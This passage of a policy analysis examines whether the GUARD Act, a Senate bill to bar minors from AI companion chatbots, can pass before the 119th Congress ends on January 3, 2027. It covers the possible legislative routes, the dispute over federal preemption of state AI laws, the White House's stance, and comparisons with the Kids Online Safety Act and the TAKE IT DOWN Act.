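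By mid-November, some senators hoped to avoid separate floor debates. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that they saw the annual defense policy bill as a possible way to pass such legislation. No amendment that would add the GUARD Act to that bill has been found.

The rival bills have probably made the Senate more likely to pass some rules on chatbots but less likely to include a full ban. Senators could add the two crimes and the notice that a chatbot isn't human to any of the other proposals without much rewriting, but the ban is harder to combine with them. Hawley and Cruz could agree to ban AI companions for minors and use family accounts for ordinary assistants, but Cruz would have to accept the part of the GUARD Act that leaves parents no choice.

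## What would it take for the bill to become law?

The Senate and the House would both have to pass the same text of the GUARD Act before noon on January 3, 2027, when the 119th Congress ends. In early December, the House had about two weeks of scheduled work left, so the only realistic way to pass the bill in time was to include it in a larger year-end package. There are no reports that such a package includes it.

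If the deadline passes, the sponsors can introduce the bill again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

### How much time is left

A new Congress begins at noon on January 3 of each odd-numbered year, according to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The president can sign a bill shortly after the Congress that passed it has ended. Joe Biden signed the Social Security Fairness Act on January 5, 2025, two days into the next Congress. But if Congress has adjourned for good and the president does not sign a bill within ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill dies and Congress cannot override that.

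The House planned to work until December 17, according to KIRO 7's *Election 2026* (2026). From Monday, December 7, that leaves at most nine working days, and probably fewer, because members often travel on Mondays and Fridays.

We found no published end date for the Senate. It would have nine weekdays, like the House, if it stopped on the same day, or 18 if it worked up to January 3 and took off only Christmas Day and New Year's Day.

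### The possible routes

| Route | What it needs | Main obstacle in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, by unanimous consent | No objection in the Senate, then a House vote | One senator can stop it |
| Alone, over an objection | 60 senators, then a House vote | It would use up nearly all the remaining days |
| In a children's safety package | A deal between the chambers, then votes in both | They still disagree about social media |
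| In the year-end package | Agreement among leaders to include it, then votes in both chambers | No sign that negotiators have included it |

#### Passing the bill alone

Overcoming an objection in the Senate takes seven or eight days of session. If Thune started on December 7, the Senate would finish around December 15 or 16, and the House would have a day or two to act. Thune would also have to set aside a government funding bill that is due on December 11. Unanimous consent is therefore the only way to pass the bill on its own in the time available.

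The House could then take up S. 3062 under the fast-track procedure it used for the KIDS Act, which requires a two-thirds majority. The KIDS Act only narrowly reached that majority, even with a deal between the parties, and the GUARD Act has no such deal. House members can force a vote with a discharge petition, but that takes 218 signatures and then normally a wait of seven legislative days, so it's too late to use one this year.

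The House can also ignore a bill that the Senate has passed. In January 2026 the Senate passed S. 1837, which would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. The House hadn't taken it up by November 17, when supporters including Paris Hilton held a press conference to demand action, Mollenkamp reported.

#### A children's safety package

The Senate could replace the text of the KIDS Act, which the House has passed, with a tougher package and send the bill back to the House. That package could include parts of the GUARD Act alongside the Kids Online Safety Act and the proposals that the Commerce Committee approved in August.

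Several senators had already called the House package "toothless," according to Law360, so they would want much more than the House has accepted. Adding the GUARD Act, which belongs to the Judiciary Committee, would also bring in a second Senate committee, since the Kids Online Safety Act and Cruz's chatbot bill belong to Commerce. The two chairmen would have to agree on how to handle AI companions before anyone bargained with the House, and two weeks is very little time to do that.

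#### The year-end package

Members of Congress try to attach other proposals to bills that Congress must pass, or feels it must. The two main bills of this kind each December are a spending bill that keeps the government open and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy.

In September, Congress extended government funding through December 11 (Roll Call, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*, 2026). The NDAA has had more difficulty passing. The House passed its version in July by only 216-212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked the bill that month because they opposed how the administration was handling the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026).

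On December 3 Thune took a step toward combining the two by filing a motion to advance a shell bill, whose text the Senate can replace with a final deal (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). That deal could include stopgap funding, the NDAA and the farm bill. Thune said negotiators might release the text on the weekend of December 5 and 6, but added, "we'll see if it comes together."

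No provision on companion chatbots and children has turned up in coverage of either chamber's NDAA or of the spending talks. But Mollenkamp reported in November that a package of changes to the Senate's NDAA includes another of Hawley's bills, a proposal with Durbin to let more victims of online sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. The proposal would also penalize certain platforms that fail to report child sexual abuse material.

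So the defense bill is open to child-safety proposals from the Judiciary Committee, and Hawley has already used that opening for a different proposal. The same week, he and Durbin introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing cases about children harmed online into private arbitration, which would address the problem Jane Doe described to the subcommittee in 2025. This suggests that Hawley was focused late in the session on the right to sue, which the GUARD Act doesn't include.

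Adding the GUARD Act to the NDAA at this stage would take more than Thune's approval. Negotiators usually consult the senior Republican and senior Democrat on each committee responsible for an outside proposal, in both chambers. In the Senate, those would include Grassley and Durbin of the Judiciary Committee, who both voted for the GUARD Act. In the House, negotiators would consult the leaders of the Judiciary Committee and of the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Energy and Commerce leaders, Guthrie and Pallone, had just negotiated much milder chatbot rules.

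The package itself could also fail. Rosenberg and Rainey reported that it was unclear whether Trump and House Republicans would accept limits on military operations against Iran. In December 2024, a year-end spending deal failed after Trump and Elon Musk attacked it, as did several unrelated bills that negotiators had included in it.

### The fight over state AI laws

Any deal on chatbots also faces a dispute over preemption, or whether federal law should displace state laws. AI companies and the White House want a single national standard, but many state officials and senators from both parties want states to keep the power to pass stricter laws.

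Supporters of a national standard say companies can't sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. Ambrose warned of a "patchwork" that would complicate compliance without protecting children. Opponents answer that Congress has passed almost nothing on chatbots, so overriding state laws could leave families with no protection.

Attempts to settle the matter have gone on for more than a year:

- **July 2025.** The Senate voted 99-1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, a vote recorded on the news aggregator Newsroom America. Blackburn had negotiated a compromise that exempted some child-safety laws, but dropped it because she thought the exemption was too weak.
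- **December 2025.** Preemption came up again during talks on that year's NDAA, as the conservative group CPI (2025) noted. Congress left it out. Trump then signed an executive order on December 11 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked advisers to draft a national law.
- **March 2026.** The White House published its recommendations for that law, which included a chapter on children.
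- **June 4, 2026.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a draft AI bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also write some existing federal AI programs into law, as Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported.
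- **June 10, 2026.** Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported that the administration was offering Congress a trade. Congress would block state AI laws and in return get the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Free speech groups objected.

Obernolte and Trahan were still promoting their comprehensive AI bill, by then called the Frontier Act, in September, according to Solender.

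#### Would child-safety laws be exempt?

The White House has supported exempting state child safety laws from federal preemption, but it has described the exemption in two ways. The December 2025 order directed advisers not to propose preempting state "child safety protections." The narrower March recommendations would let states enforce "generally applicable" laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, including material generated by AI.

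A state law that bars 15-year-olds from AI companions is plainly a child-safety protection, but it isn't generally applicable because it singles out one kind of AI product. It would probably remain in force under the first wording but could well be invalidated under the second.

The order's exemption also covers only the advice to Congress. It doesn't stop the Justice Department from suing over a state's chatbot law, although suing to strike down protections for children would be politically odd.

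Laws that cover both adults and minors would be harder to classify. California requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts, and imposes further duties when the user is a minor. If Congress exempted only child-safety laws, a court might have to decide whether the protocol requirement still applied to adults.

#### What this means for the GUARD Act

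The GUARD Act would give companies little in return for the new federal duties it imposes, because it leaves in force state laws that are at least as protective. Companies would still have to follow stricter rules in any state that passed them.

Supporters of preemption could ask Hawley to drop the clause on state laws in return for a floor vote. That would be awkward for him, because he publicly opposed preemption in 2025. Dropping the clause could also lose him the support of Democrats, who make up most of the bill's backers.

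The reverse arrangement looks easier to imagine. A national AI law could preempt state rules on advanced models, exempt child safety, and include some version of the GUARD Act to win votes. The federal age verification in the June offer is the obvious place for it. But the clause in the GUARD Act limits only what that act displaces. If Congress also passed a broad preemption law, that law could still override the state protections that the GUARD Act leaves in place.

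#### How state laws change the pressure

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures this year. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes states as filling a vacuum left by Congress.

Each new state law gives companies more reason to negotiate a national standard in Washington. But they want a federal law that replaces the state rules, and the GUARD Act wouldn't do that. Companies such as Google are also trying to shape the state rules, as McQue reported, and a company that finds those rules acceptable has less need for a federal deal.

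Members of Congress can cite state laws as a reason to act or an excuse not to. A senator from California can point out that the state already regulates companion chatbots and lets injured users sue. The senator might also note that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that law in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill the same day because he feared it could lead to a total ban on minors using such products. The GUARD Act would impose nationwide rules close to those in the bill Newsom vetoed.

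### What has the White House said about chatbots and children?

No public statement by President Trump has been found for or against the GUARD Act, or on whether minors should be allowed to use AI companions.

Trump has mentioned children mainly while arguing for preemption. In November 2025, he posted that Congress could set one federal standard in a way that "protects children" and prevents censorship. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in December that states could still enforce general laws protecting children from online predators and sexually explicit material. Neither mentioned simulated friendship or romance.

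The March 2026 recommendations are the closest thing to an administration policy on the subject. They asked Congress to do the following:

- give parents tools to manage their children's privacy, screen time and exposure to content
- require "age assurance" on AI services that minors are likely to use, with a parent's attestation as one example
- require features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm
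- avoid vague content standards and open-ended liability

The recommendations address sexual content and self-harm, as the GUARD Act does, but quite differently. Under Hawley's bill, a parent's word would not be enough to establish a child's age, and a parent could not approve a companion. The recommendations' warning about vague standards resembles EFF's and NetChoice's criticism of the bill's definition of a companion. In its written recommendations, the White House is closer to Cruz's family accounts than to Hawley's ban.

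The administration has taken some action of its own. The FTC opened its 2025 chatbot inquiry under Andrew Ferguson, Trump's choice for chairman, who called protecting children online a top priority.

In his best-known remark on AI this fall, a September post that Solender quoted, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax." That is weak evidence of how he would treat this bill, because he could dismiss that idea and still sign a law about chatbots and teenagers.

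### Two earlier bills

Two other recent bills about online harm had strong support in the Senate. The Kids Online Safety Act died in the House, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law.

| | Kids Online Safety Act | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Platforms must take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors | Platforms must remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request |
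| Senate | Passed 91-3 on July 30, 2024 | Passed by unanimous consent on February 13, 2025 |
| House | No floor vote | Passed 409-2 on April 28, 2025 |
| Large technology companies | Divided | Several in favor, including Meta and Google |
| President | Biden urged Congress to pass it | Trump promised to sign it |
| Result | Lapsed on January 3, 2025 | Signed on May 19, 2025 |

The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act with five months left in that Congress, as part of a package with a children's privacy bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a weakened version that September. Speaker Mike Johnson then declined to bring it to the floor, citing concerns about free speech. A last attempt in December, with new wording that Musk's company X had helped negotiate, didn't change his mind.

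Johnson was also speaker when the House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but that bill was much narrower. It made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them. It didn't require anyone to judge whether a website's design was reasonably safe. Melania Trump campaigned for it at the Capitol in March 2025, and President Trump praised it in his address to Congress the next day.

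The outcome seems to have depended on support from a president of the speaker's own party, for a bill that the largest companies could accept. A president's support alone can't fully explain it, because Biden backed the Kids Online Safety Act and the House still didn't pass it. Civil-liberties objections didn't decide the outcome either, since EFF opposed both bills.

The GUARD Act's two crimes are fairly narrow and forbid things that almost nobody defends, much like those in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Its companion ban and age checks raise the free speech problems that stopped the Kids Online Safety Act, perhaps in a sharper form. The bill also lacks both advantages that helped in 2025, as no large AI company has endorsed it and the White House hasn't taken it up.

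Mike Lee, who cast one of the three votes against the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024, now cosponsors the GUARD Act. A senator who distrusts regulators might well prefer a flat rule about age to a broad duty that an agency can interpret.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is also the more encouraging example for a bill that runs out of time. The Senate first passed it on December 3, 2024, a month before the end of that Congress. Negotiators added it to a year-end spending deal, but the deal collapsed and the bill died when the Congress ended. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it on January 16, 2025, and it became law four months later.

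### What happens if the bill lapses?

Hawley or another senator would file the bill again after January 3, and it would get a new number. The 22-0 vote and the place on the calendar would no longer count. The sponsors would have to collect cosponsors again, and the bill would normally go back to the Judiciary Committee for another markup.

The sponsors could save a lot of work on a new bill by starting from the substitute, which one committee has already approved. They could also fix the "emotional disclosures" clause before anyone votes. Senate rules let a senator put a new bill directly on the calendar without sending it to committee, although that does not help it get a vote.

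#### Which sponsors return

Fourteen of the bill's 20 sponsors and cosponsors, including Hawley, Blumenthal and Britt, have terms that run until at least January 2029. Durbin is retiring. Warner, Coons, Cotton and Ricketts were up for election in November. Blackburn has four years left in the Senate but entered the race for governor of Tennessee.

Durbin may be the hardest to replace, because he could have expected to become chairman of the Judiciary Committee in January. Whitehouse, the next Democrat in seniority, also cosponsored the bill, but the party has to approve its committee leaders.

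#### Who will control Congress

KIRO 7 reported that by the morning after the election, Democrats had won 54 Senate seats, with two races undecided, and 228 House seats, with 68 undecided. A House majority is 218 seats.

Republicans will therefore lose the power to set the agenda in both chambers. A Democrat, probably Schumer, will decide which bills reach the Senate floor. Grassley will lose the chair of the Judiciary Committee, Cruz will lose the chair of Commerce, and Hawley will no longer chair the subcommittee that held the chatbot hearings. Blumenthal would be better placed to ask for a vote, and he and Hawley might swap roles so that a member of the majority leads the bill.

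Supporters would still need 60 votes to get past an objection. With 54 to 56 Democrats, they would need at least four to six Republicans, even if every Democrat agreed. Hawley, Britt, Lee and Lankford make four. Unanimous Democratic support is uncertain because Padilla has doubts about age verification and Schatz has his own bill with Cruz.

The change could matter more in the House. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is the presumptive speaker, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep a bill off the floor. Pallone, the likely chairman of Energy and Commerce, accepted chatbot rules without a ban when he was in the minority, but it isn't clear whether he preferred them or they were all he could get. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has also proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI to party leaders, Solender reported. Such a committee could draw attention to chatbots, or become a place to send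 difficult bills for further study.

Chatbots will compete with many other issues for lawmakers' attention. Jeffries's statement about his December 3 call with Trump emphasized health care and immigration, according to Rosenberg and Rainey.

Democrats may also want a different bill. The new majority could add to the GUARD Act a right to sue AI companies, which Durbin has long wanted. Bereaved families and trial lawyers would welcome it, but some Republicans would not, nor would the White House, which has warned against open-ended liability. Trump will still be president, so the bill would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

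If a new GUARD Act moved as fast as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did in 2025, Trump could sign it in May 2027. With the same 180-day delay, companies would have to freeze their companion accounts that November, a little over two years after Hawley first introduced the bill.
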